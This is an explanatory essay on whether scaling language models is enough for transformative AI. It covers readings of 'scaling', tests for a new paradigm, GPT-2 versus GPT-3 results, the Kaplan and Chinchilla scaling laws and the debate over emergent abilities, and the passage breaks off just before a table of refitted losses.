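# Is scaling enough for transformative AI, or is a new paradigm needed?

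## What "scaling alone" and "a new paradigm" mean

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about what it would take to build systems that change the world as much as industrialisation did. Some expect such systems to come mainly from scaling, which means making the present kind of model larger and training it on more data with more computing power. The scaling hypothesis is the view that scaling will eventually produce general intelligence. Others think a different kind of idea is needed first, which they usually call a new paradigm.

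People who built the current systems disagree about whether scaling is enough. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, said before leaving Meta in 2025 that human-level AI would not come "just by scaling LLMs", the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks the field has moved from an age of scaling back to an age of research. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes both men. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, took the other side in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), where he argued that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one much simpler training process.

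In *What comes after AGI?*, an essay for Google DeepMind, Genewein (2026) lists scaling and "technological paradigm shifts" as separate routes to superintelligence. In practice the two are hard to separate. Almost everyone agrees that both scale and new ideas help, so the answer depends largely on how one interprets LeCun's word "just".

### How a language model learns

A large language model is a neural network, a very long series of multiplications and additions whose result depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Large models have hundreds of billions of parameters. Pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, sets their values.

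Developers gather a huge body of text and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes in a passage and, at each position, gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program compares those probabilities with the actual next token, adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made that token more probable, and repeats the process on more text. No one has to label the text, because it already contains the correct next token at each position.

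The error in these predictions is called the loss. For each prediction, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token: zero for certainty, about 0.7 for a probability of one half, and about 2.3 for one tenth. Developers average it over text they kept out of training. OpenAI, which calls it log-perplexity, reports about 0.91 for GPT-4 on a body of its own computer code. If OpenAI also used natural logarithms, that is equivalent to choosing among about two and a half equally likely tokens. The loss cannot fall to zero, because text is not perfectly predictable, and nobody knows how low it can go.

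Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) that go into training. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived a simple estimate of it. To process one token, a network uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N operations. Working out the corrections takes about twice as much again, or 4N. That makes 6N for each token, and for a whole training run:

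training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The paper's text collection came to 22.9 billion tokens, and its largest models had 1.5 billion parameters. Training one of those models on the whole collection once would take 6 × 1.5 billion × 22.9 billion, or about 2.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A machine doing a million billion operations a second would need about two days and nine hours. The formula also counts repeated tokens, and the paper's standard run processed about 131 billion tokens, going over the same text nearly six times. That raises the total for the largest model to about 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to figures reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report. The figures came from Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, who also co-wrote the 2020 paper. 10²⁶ FLOP is some 80,000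 times the total for that paper's largest model.

Post-training is all training after pretraining. It includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely.

### What would count as transformative

"Transformative AI" usually means, roughly, AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. This definition comes from Holden Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving).

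Because that definition leaves much to judgment, Karnofsky added a more detailed one, which an AI system can meet in any of several ways. It qualifies if it can do, unaided, everything human scientists do in developing a technology that then drives such a transition. It also qualifies if it can perform the tasks that accounted for most full-time jobs in 2016, or for more than half of the world's wages, at about the cost of hiring people, or if it drives the transition itself, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might.

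Open Philanthropy later found that most readers took the definition to mean something much smaller, like a "fourth industrial revolution". It noted that the industrial revolution changed six measures of human well-being and empowerment far more than the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars did.

Transformative AI is defined by its effects on the world, while terms such as human-level AI and artificial general intelligence (AGI) describe what a system can do, typically any intellectual task that a person can. Karnofsky meant "transformative" to be the looser term. A system that greatly sped up a few important sciences could qualify while lacking many ordinary human abilities. So scaling might be enough for transformative AI even if LeCun is right that it will not produce human-level AI.

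Exceptional ability in one field is also not enough to make an AI transformative in Karnofsky's sense. OpenAI writes of "transformative capabilities" that its recent models have shown in mathematics and cybersecurity, and reports groundbreaking mathematical results. By Karnofsky's definition, those results would count only if they led to a change on the scale of industrialisation, and an AI could solve famous open problems without much changing most people's work or income.

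### Three readings of "scaling alone"

On the parameters-only reading, scaling means enlarging the network and changing nothing else. Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that returns diminish when the model grows and the data do not. They estimated that a model eight times larger needs about five times the data to avoid a penalty. The reading still matters because parameter count is the usual measure of a model's size, and people easily mistake it for scale itself.

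On the fixed-recipe reading, developers can increase parameters, data and compute together but keep the network design, training objective and procedure the same. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes much of OpenAI's progress from GPT-1 in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023 in nearly these terms, as a millionfold increase in pretraining achieved by "doing more-or-less the same thing at ever-larger scales".

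Most defenders of scaling inside the companies mean something looser than either. On the steady-invention reading, the general approach stays the same (a large neural network, a great deal of data, and as much compute as the developer can afford) while engineers keep improving the parts. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, describes this process in his early 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He writes that companies regularly find "compute multipliers", ideas that deliver the same performance with less compute. Many reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 1.2, some by a factor of 2, and a very few by a factor of 10. Amodei guessed that together they cut the compute needed for a given result about fourfold each year. Researchers call such gains algorithmic progress, and they call training compute multiplied by those gains effective compute. If Amodei's guess is right, a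 company that bought no more chips would still have sixteen times as much effective compute after two years.

The steady-invention reading is hard to refute because its supporters can add any idea that works to the list of improvements afterwards and count it as a success for scaling. An exchange from March 2026 illustrates the problem. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he would bet on finding another network design as big an advance as the transformer was over its predecessor, the LSTM. Nearly all current language models use the transformer. The critic Gary Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, took this as a concession. It is one if Altman had been defending a fixed recipe, but not if he had always expected large inventions along the way.

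### Three tests for a new paradigm

To exclude anything, the term "scaling" needs a criterion for when an invention is too big to count as an improvement to the parts. Researchers use at least three such criteria, usually without separating them.

One test, the slope test, is whether a change alters how fast performance improves with compute or only where the curve starts. The part of the loss above the floor tends to shrink as a fixed power of compute. If that power is one sixth, halving this part of the loss takes 64 times the compute, and quartering it takes 4,096 times. An idea that doubles efficiency everywhere halves both figures. An idea that raises the power to one fifth reduces them to 32 and 1,024, a twofold and then a fourfold saving, and the saving keeps growing with scale.

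For years the evidence suggested that inventions rarely change the exponent of a scaling law. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) trained models for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on increasing amounts of data. Better model designs lowered the error but did not change the exponent. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) likewise found little sign of changing exponents. By contrast, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the efficiency gained between 2017 and 2023 to changes whose value grows with scale, including the move from LSTMs to transformers.

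It is still an open question whether a change of design can alter the scaling exponents. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that the exponents of today's language models, including the figure of one sixth above, follow from very general features of how the models work, so that changes of design or data move only the coefficients. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, report experiments in which design did change the exponent. They added layers to a network partway through training and compared it with a standard transformer. The standard one needed 1.55 times the compute to match it at 10²⁰ FLOP and 1.8 times at 1.2 × 10²¹, and they project 2.7 times at 10²⁵. That projection extrapolates across almost four orders of magnitude, and over a short range a fit can mistake a shifted curve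 for a steeper one. But Liu and Gore tested their theory on families of ordinary transformers, so their tests cannot show how a less ordinary design would scale. In their theory, loss also falls slowly with depth because the layers of current models do much the same job as one another, and Chen and colleagues were trying to get more use out of depth.

Even with a clean result, the slope test could count a small change as a new paradigm when few people would call it one. Chen and colleagues found that the exponent also improved with one small addition to a standard transformer, which rescales the signal between blocks of layers and mixes an earlier block's output back in.

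Under the new-source test, an approach counts as a new paradigm if it learns from a new source. Pretraining uses a fixed stock of existing text. A system that learned from its own attempts, or from acting in the physical world, would therefore qualify, even if its network had a familiar design.

Another test, the replacement test, is whether a different network or training objective has replaced the old one. The move from LSTMs to transformers passes. Some replacements are more fundamental than others. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* arranges the discoveries behind current models as a family tree, from neural networks in the 1950s through modern deep learning around 2010 to the transformer in 2017 and long chains of reasoning in 2024. Someone who calls for a new paradigm can then say how far back up the tree the field must go. On this account, LeCun would go back past the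 transformer but might stay within deep learning. Marcus wants to combine deep learning with something else.

### Reinforcement learning under the tests

Reinforcement learning on a pretrained language model, the method behind the reasoning models that appeared in late 2024, shows how much the tests' results can differ.

Reinforcement learning looks like a new paradigm if the test is whether a method learns from a new source of data. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) explains that pretraining approximates a static, external dataset, whereas reinforcement learning uses what the model itself generates. The model may find correct solutions by trial and error that no person has written down.

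The replacement test gives a mixed result for reinforcement learning. The network is the same transformer as before, and training starts from its existing parameters. The objective is different, since training now rewards success at a task instead of accurate prediction of the next token. Even that difference is debatable, because the 2026 essay *The sample efficiency black hole* treats reinforcement learning as a way of producing data. On this view, developers use compute to find answers that pass a check, then train the model to predict those answers, much as it once learned to predict web pages.

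The result of the slope test depends on the measure. IT之家 reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 both have a pretraining loss of about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on a capability index that Anthropic uses. That is a large jump, but two models are too few to estimate a slope. Toby Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* estimates one from OpenAI's benchmark data and finds it shallow. A gain that takes 100 times more compute when the model answers takes about 10,000 times more compute in reinforcement learning. This estimate doesn't support a steeper curve, but it can't rule one out either, because Ord compares reinforcement learning with longer answers and not with pretraining.

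Amodei calls this method a new paradigm, Pachocki of OpenAI describes it as a way to elicit abilities that pretraining has already created, and the black-hole essay classes it as more and better data. All three views are consistent with every number above, so the disagreement is partly about terminology, but they lead to different predictions. If reinforcement learning is mostly manufactured data, each new skill should need its own large supply of expert examples, which the essay estimates at hundreds of specialists' worth. Pachocki's account implies that a better pretrained model should have abilities nobody planned for. Either prediction could turn out to be wrong.

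## From GPT-2 to GPT-3: what a hundredfold increase in size changed

OpenAI carried out the best-known test of scaling between February 2019 and May 2020. It went from GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, to GPT-3, with 175 billion, and changed the network's design very little.

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes GPT-2 as a direct enlargement of an earlier model, GPT, with more than ten times the parameters and more than ten times the training data. It learned only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to. With a suitable prompt, it could answer some questions, summarise and translate a little, although nobody had trained it for those tasks. It broke records on several tests of word prediction but fell well short of specialised systems at question answering and translation.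 It also made basic errors about the physical world, such as describing fires burning under water. OpenAI expected more compute and data to help, reasoning that answering a question or translating a sentence is a special case of predicting text.

### What changed besides size

GPT-3 tested that expectation. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) kept GPT-2's transformer but made one change to attention, the part of the network that relates each token to earlier ones. In alternate layers, each token could draw on only some of the earlier tokens, which saves computation.

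The data changed much more. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) puts GPT-3's training text at 570 gigabytes, about fourteen times GPT-2's. Most of it came from Common Crawl, a messy archive of the web. Brown and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise pages that resembled text they trusted, and used it to cut 45 terabytes to 570 gigabytes. They also removed near-duplicates and added books, Wikipedia and an enlarged version of GPT-2's own collection. Training favoured the trusted sources, so over 300 billion tokens the model went through Wikipedia 3.4 times but less than half of the filtered Common Crawl. OpenAI had filtered GPT-2's text to leave only English, but about 7% of the words in GPT-3's were in other languages, so GPT-3's better translations can't be credited to size alone.

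The step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 is therefore a slightly loose test of the fixed-recipe reading, because the recipe for the data improved. Brown and colleagues also ran a much cleaner experiment on parameters alone, training eight versions of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each for 300 billion tokens of the same mixture. Apart from size, the versions differed in little more than technical settings such as the learning rate. Training compute still rose with size, reaching 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP for the largest version, about 260 times the total for the largest model in Kaplan and colleagues' study.

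One of the eight versions had 1.3 billion parameters, close to GPT-2's 1.5 billion, so comparing the two shows roughly how much the new data and longer training helped without the extra size. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, GPT-2 scored 63.2%, the 1.3-billion version 63.6% and the full GPT-3 76.2%. On the Winograd test, which asks what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, the three scores were 70.7%, 76.9% and 88.3%. Most of the improvement on these two tests therefore seems to have come from size. The comparison isn't exact, because a word filter helped GPT-2 on LAMBADA, and GPT-3's training text contained 132 of the 273 Winograd problems, though in a different format.

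### Learning from examples in the prompt

Before GPT-3, developers usually adapted a language model to a task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on thousands of labelled examples. Brown and colleagues instead tried few-shot learning, in which the prompt contains solved examples, typically between 10 and 100, followed by a new problem. The model's parameters stay fixed, so any learning takes place in the computation it performs as it processes the prompt.

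One task in the GPT-3 paper was to recover a word after a random symbol had been inserted between each pair of letters. The full GPT-3 succeeded 8% of the time with no examples, 45% with one example, and 67% with a hundred. Small models gained almost nothing from the same hundred examples. The table gives few-shot scores, in per cent, for this task and four others.

| Parameters | Trivia questions | Removing symbols | Two-digit addition | Three-digit addition | Does one text imply another? (chance is 33) |
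|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 7.0 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.15 | 32.1 |
| 350 million | 16.3 | 0.3 | 4.1 | 0.45 | 32.5 |
| 760 million | 26.5 | 2.2 | 3.5 | 0.30 | 30.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 32.1 | 4.2 | 4.5 | 0.55 | 32.5 |
| 2.7 billion | 42.3 | 6.6 | 8.9 | 0.75 | 33.5 |
| 6.7 billion | 51.6 | 11.0 | 11.9 | 0.90 | 33.1 |
| 13 billion | 57.5 | 27.3 | 55.5 | 8.40 | 33.3 |
| 175 billion | 71.2 | 67.2 | 100 | 80.4 | 36.8 |

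Knowledge of trivia grew with every increase in size, but addition hardly improved until 13 billion parameters and then improved sharply. Memorisation doesn't explain the arithmetic, because when Brown and colleagues searched the training text for their 2,000 three-digit additions, they found only 17. GPT-3's mistakes also looked like those of someone doing the sum, such as forgetting to carry a one.

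Larger models also made better use of examples. On LAMBADA, adding examples in a fill-in-the-blank format lowered the smallest model's accuracy from 42.7% to 22.0% but raised the largest one's from 76.2% to 86.4%. With these prompts, even the version with 2.7 billion parameters scored 78.1%, ten points above the previous record, set by a model with 17 billion. Better prompting had made up for a sixfold difference in size. Gains of this kind count as scaling under the steady-invention reading but not under the fixed-recipe reading.

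Without any fine-tuning, GPT-3 beat the best fine-tuned system's score of 68.0% on trivia questions. On SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks, it scored 71.8%, slightly above the 69.0% of a fine-tuned model called BERT-Large but far below the record of 89.0%. People who tried to tell its short news articles from human-written ones were right 52% of the time, barely better than chance.

### Where GPT-3 stayed weak, and what its authors doubted

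GPT-3 did badly when it had to compare two pieces of text. Asked whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, it scored 49.4%, no better than guessing. In the last column of the table, the seven smaller models perform at chance and the largest is only a little better. On the harder set of RACE, a reading-comprehension test taken from English exams in Chinese schools, GPT-3 scored 46.8%, while the best fine-tuned system scored 90.0%. No version could reliably spell a reversed word forwards. In longer passages, GPT-3 lost coherence or contradicted itself, and it had trouble with questions such as whether cheese will melt in the fridge.

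Brown and colleagues thought some of this might come from the network's design, because GPT-3 reads only from left to right and comparing two sentences may require looking back. They had a more general worry about next-token prediction, which gives every token equal weight, so the model gains as much from guessing a filler word as from guessing an important one. A useful assistant should also act towards goals, and prediction alone doesn't train it to do that. Text leaves out a great deal that people learn from seeing and handling things. They concluded that scaling up pure prediction "is likely to hit limits" and would probably need a different approach alongside it. They suggested learning the objective from people, using reinforcement learning, and adding images.

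In 2020, some of the people most closely associated with scaling did not expect the fixed recipe to be enough. Amodei led the paper's research, Kaplan supplied the scaling laws, and the paper credits Sutskever as an early advocate of scaling. Developers later adopted all three suggestions. Whether that vindicates scaling or its critics depends largely on whether reinforcement learning counts as one more improvement or as a new paradigm.

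Brown and colleagues raised two further doubts about GPT-3. It needed far more text than a person encounters in a lifetime, and it was unclear whether it learned new tasks from the prompt or only recognised tasks it had met in training. They thought the answer varied by task, since the model must have learned translation in training but could more plausibly have learned made-up tasks, such as unscrambling words, from the prompt.

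### The scaling law

OpenAI had a quantitative reason to expect a larger model to work. In January 2020, Kaplan and colleagues had fitted this relation between the loss and the number of parameters:

loss ∝ parameters^−0.076

Multiplying the parameters by some factor multiplies the loss by that factor raised to the power −0.076. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters to GPT-2's 1.5 billion, a factor of about 117, and 117^−0.076 is about 0.70, so the law predicts that the loss falls by about 30%. With the constants that Kaplan and colleagues fitted, it falls from about 2.30 to about 1.60. A loss of 2.30 corresponds to choosing among ten equally likely tokens, and 1.60 to choosing among five.

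These returns diminish quickly. Doubling the parameters reduces the loss by only 5%, and halving the loss would require about 9,000 times as many parameters. The exponent is much smaller than the one sixth discussed earlier, partly because it describes the whole loss, with no allowance for a floor. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) includes a floor in the law and treats it as a local fit, whose slope may differ under other conditions. Kaplan and colleagues knew that their curve would have to flatten eventually.

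The law holds only under certain conditions. The parameter count must exclude the tables that turn tokens and their positions into numbers, because including them blurs the trend. There must be enough data that it doesn't limit the model's performance, and training must continue until the loss has almost stopped falling. Kaplan and colleagues fitted the law to models of at most 1.5 billion parameters, so applying it to GPT-3 means extrapolating more than a hundredfold. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) points out that researchers usually fit such laws with the network design and the training data held constant. The laws can therefore predict the effect of scaling up one combination of design and data, but not whether another combination would do better.

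GPT-3 met neither the data condition nor the training condition. By Kaplan and colleagues' own rule for avoiding a data penalty, a model with 175 billion parameters needs about a trillion tokens, and GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion. Brown and colleagues stopped training early on purpose, following Kaplan and colleagues' advice that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about five times larger and use only about twice the data. DeepMind's Chinchilla work later corrected that advice.

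A second law from the same study is a better guide for a run like this. It relates loss to training compute, assuming the best model size for each budget, and has an exponent of −0.050. GPT-3 took 132 times the compute of its 1.3-billion-parameter version, so under this law its loss should be 132^−0.050, or about 0.78, times that of the smaller model. Brown and colleagues found that their models followed a power law in compute for another two orders of magnitude, with only slight deviations.

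The published scores of GPT-2 and GPT-3 allow a rough check of the predicted factor of 0.70. On the Penn Treebank, a collection of text that predates the modern internet, perplexity (the number of equally likely choices that would be as hard to guess among) fell from 35.8 for GPT-2 to 20.5 for GPT-3. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so it fell from 3.58 to 3.02, a factor of 0.84. On the final words of LAMBADA passages, perplexity fell from 8.6 to 3.0, which means the loss fell by a factor of about 0.51. The predicted factor lies between these two, but it was a prediction for text like the training text, and the same increase in size can help much more on some text than on other text.

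Kaplan and colleagues also worked out where their formulas must fail. Above about 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, their compute law predicts a lower loss than their data law allows. They speculated that language models might reach their maximum performance around that point, having extracted all the reliable information in text. GPT-3 used about a third of that compute. Developers have since trained models with far more compute than this estimated limit, and models have kept improving.

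### The argument drawn from GPT-3

The general case for scale predates GPT-3. A month after GPT-2 appeared, the reinforcement-learning researcher Rich Sutton (2019) argued in *The Bitter Lesson*, from seventy years of AI research, that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Researchers tend to assume that their computing power will stay constant, in which case the way to improve a system is to build in what people know about the problem. But computation keeps getting cheaper, so methods that can use more of it, mainly search and learning, overtake the hand-built ones. Andy Matuschak's note *Rich Sutton* lists chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision as cases.

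People often cite Sutton's lesson in support of scaling language models. The lesson favours general methods over built-in knowledge, but it doesn't imply that next-token prediction on transformers is the right general method. Someone who wants a new paradigm can accept all of it, provided the new method also improves with more computation.

*The scaling hypothesis*, an essay by the writer Gwern Branwen (2020) with the same date as the GPT-3 paper, made the more specific claim that neural networks generalise better and acquire new abilities as they absorb more data and compute, even at sizes that are trivial by the standards of the world economy. The argument from falling loss to general intelligence runs roughly as follows. More compute and data will keep lowering the loss. Learning spelling, grammar and common facts lowers it part of the way, but the remaining errors are on tokens that take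 understanding to predict. For example, the only dependable way to predict the last line of a worked sum is to do the sum. So if the loss becomes low enough, the model must have learned to reason, even though no one designed it to.

GPT-3 was evidence for the middle step of this argument. *The Scaling Hypothesis* reports that most people, Branwen included, were surprised that so large an increase did not bring diminishing returns. This makes sense as a claim about abilities, but not about the loss, where returns had always diminished. The loss fell by perhaps a quarter, and with that fall GPT-3 gained the ability to add and to pick up a task from examples.

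*Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, written two years after GPT-3, reports that the consensus when the model came out was "GPT-3: A Disappointing Paper", because training a model more than 100 times larger had brought only moderate gains on benchmarks. Shortly before GPT-3, some researchers had concluded that expanding hardware and data was not the way forward, because a recent doubling in model size had added just 1.5 points on the LAMBADA benchmark. GPT-3 added 8 points on LAMBADA without examples in the prompt and 18 with them, though results from the 2.7-billion-parameter version showed that much of the 18-point gain came from the style of prompt.

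The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis made the best-known reply in *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020). They argued that GPT-3 writes fluently but has a poor grasp of reality, with "no sense whatsoever about how those words relate to the world". If they are right, the scaling argument has a gap between prediction and understanding. A model might keep improving its predictions by learning which words go together, without ever forming a picture of the situation the words describe.

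Marcus and Davis's evidence was a set of 157 prompts about everyday situations, which they published in full as *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*. Douglas Summers-Stay ran the prompts for them because OpenAI had refused them access to GPT-3. They acknowledged that the prompts were not a representative sample. They had designed them to be hard, tried them first on a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and dropped the ones it handled sensibly. The results show that GPT-3 made elementary mistakes, but not how often it made them or whether a larger model would make them too.

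The blogger Stephen Downes objected that the errors Marcus and Davis cited were mistakes in language that happened to correspond to factual errors. Marcus later wrote *What does it mean when an AI fails?* in answer to the blogger Scott Alexander, who had described a cycle in which critics name tasks that need true intelligence, a bigger pattern-matcher does them anyway, and the critics find harder ones. Such a cycle would be strong evidence against a critic who claimed that pattern-matchers could not do a given task. It is weaker evidence against Marcus and Davis's claim about what causes the failures, but such a claim should at some point predict a failure that lasts.

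Another sceptical essay, *larger language models may disappoint you*, did predict that GPT-3's successors would not be smart in any way that GPT-3 was not. It argued that they would write text that sounded more like abstract reasoning, and "little will come of it". That was wrong, since OpenAI's recent models have produced groundbreaking mathematics. But those models had reinforcement learning as well as better pretraining, so their success supports the steady-invention reading and is only weak evidence about what scaling the fixed recipe can do.

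### Why a smooth curve does not predict abilities

Even if the loss falls exactly as the law predicts, we can't infer from it what a model will be able to do. Kaplan and colleagues warned about this before GPT-3 existed. They compared the loss to the size of an economy, which grows smoothly without showing which inventions are behind the growth.

The loss is an average over every token, so one new skill can greatly change what a model can do while barely changing the average. Suppose that one token in 100,000 is the answer to a sum, and that a model improves from guessing among ten digits, which gives a loss of 2.3, to near certainty. The average loss falls by 0.000023. The predicted fall from GPT-2 to GPT-3 was 0.7, about 30,000 times as large. *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline*, a contribution to an online debate, apparently also by Branwen, suggests that the smooth curve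 is an average of hundreds or thousands of such jumps.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called abilities that appear in these jumps "emergent". Smaller models lack them and larger ones have them, so nobody could have predicted them by extending the trend from the smaller models. GPT-3's arithmetic was among the paper's examples.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps come mostly from how researchers score the tests. Arithmetic tests usually give credit only for a completely correct answer. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, it gets a three-digit answer right with probability p³, which stays close to zero while p is low and then climbs steeply, even if p rises steadily. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 models partial credit for nearly correct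 answers, the improvement became smooth. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on a large collection of tests appeared under two all-or-nothing measures.

The three-digit addition scores in the table show how much this explanation can account for. If the three digits are independent, a model that gets 0.90% of whole answers right gets each digit right about 21% of the time. On that assumption, digit accuracy rises from 11%, about what guessing would give, to 21% across the first six models, then to 44% for the seventh, which scores 8.4%, and 93% for the largest, which scores 80.4%. This rise is much more gradual than the raw scores suggest, but it still steepens after 6.7 billion parameters. The calculation is crude, because digits are not independent and many of the answers have four of them. The spacing of the models also exaggerates the last jump, because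 the largest model is thirteen times the size of the one before, while most of the others are about twice the size of their predecessors.

The objection is right about the curves, but the practical problem remains. An invoice with one wrong digit is wrong, so anyone who wants to use a model cares about the all-or-nothing score. A smooth measure helps forecasters only if they already know which ability to measure. In early 2020, someone with the seven smaller models could have estimated GPT-3's loss closely, and might have foreseen its arithmetic by counting correct digits, but only if they had thought to test arithmetic. Six years later Pachocki, writing for OpenAI, said it had not been clear beforehand that the abilities of the company's current models would appear at the losses where they did, and that he does not know which abilities will come next.

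## Chinchilla: why parameter count alone is the wrong quantity to scale

For two years after GPT-3, developers followed Kaplan and colleagues' advice and used most of their extra compute to make models larger. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion, but both trained on roughly as much text as GPT-3, about 300 billion tokens. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) showed that this was an inefficient way to use compute.

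### Finding the best size for a budget

On a fixed compute budget, a larger model must be trained on less text. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 transformers, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and estimated the best balance between model size and amount of text in three ways. First, they trained each size of model for four different lengths of time and noted which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each. The loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because a model that is too small lacks the capacity to make full use of its training text, and one that is too large uses up the budget before it has trained on enough. Third, they fitted a single formula for the loss to all the runs.

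The best model size grows as compute to the power 0.50, 0.49 or 0.46, depending on the method, whereas Kaplan and colleagues had estimated 0.73. With ten times the compute, a power of 0.5 means using about 3.2 times the parameters and 3.2 times the tokens, rather than favoring parameters as Kaplan and colleagues advised. The usual rule of thumb from this result is 20 tokens per parameter. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter, and Gopher on about one.

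Hoffmann and colleagues then tested the prediction at full scale. They trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, about 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times as much text.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
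| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE, harder set (reading comprehension) | 71.6% | 82.3% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 74.5% | 77.4% |

Professional-level forecasters had expected the best MMLU score in June 2023 to be 63.4%, and Chinchilla passed that more than a year early. It did worse than Gopher in only four of MMLU's 57 subjects, though these included college mathematics and formal logic.

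The comparison is imperfect because Chinchilla also used a slightly different optimiser, tokenizer and mixture of text. Its larger training set was more likely to contain some of the test material, so Hoffmann and colleagues put less weight on word prediction than on MMLU and BIG-bench. They also had only two comparable runs at this scale. But differences of seven to eleven points are hard to explain by a change of tokenizer.

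### Why the earlier advice was wrong

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually so that the model settles by the end of a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, for every model and measured losses partway through. The learning rate was still high at that point, so the loss was higher than in a run planned to stop there.

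The learning-rate schedule was a plausible explanation for the gap between Kaplan and colleagues' result and Chinchilla's, but it accounts for little of it. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) reproduced the older result and then removed the suspected causes one at a time. The exponent for model size started at 0.84. Counting the compute in the network's last layer, which Kaplan and colleagues had left out, lowered it to 0.71. Shortening the warm-up, when the learning rate rises, lowered it to 0.60, because small models had still been warming up when they should have been finishing. Matching the learning-rate schedule to each run lowered it only to 0.57. Tuning the optimiser separately for each model size brought it to 0.50, even with the learning rate held constant after warm-up.

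In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) explain most of the difference between the two laws with a single correction. Kaplan and colleagues' parameter counts excluded the tables that turn tokens into numbers, which are a negligible part of a large model but about half of one with 20 million parameters. When Pearce and Song applied the Chinchilla law to the older range of model sizes and counted parameters the older way, they got an exponent between 0.74 and 0.78.

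The two explanations differ in detail, but in both the error comes from small models. Kaplan and colleagues' curves fitted their data well, but the advice failed when developers applied it to models a hundred times larger. Any forecast that extends a scaling law far beyond its data should therefore be treated with caution.

### An infinitely large GPT-3

The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, with N for parameters and D for training tokens, is:

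L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The first term is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, the second is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on limited data. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the formula gives 1.69 + 0.061 + 0.251, or about 2.00. Making N infinite would remove the middle term, but the loss would only fall to 1.94. Chinchilla's predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, which is also about 1.94. The formula therefore predicts that Chinchilla, which is less than half the size of GPT-3, would do about as well as an infinitely large model trained on GPT-3's 300 billion tokens.

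That result depends on the coefficients, and these turned out to be faulty. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the runs by reading the position and colour of each point in a published chart. The original formula fitted them badly. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded the exponents too coarsely, and their fitting program had stopped before it reached the best answer. Their formula also implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted both their other two methods and Chinchilla itself. The corrected formula implies about 20:

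L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

Another refit, in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026), uses only the runs below 10²¹ FLOP and puts the floor at 1.91. The table shows the losses calculated from each set of coefficients.

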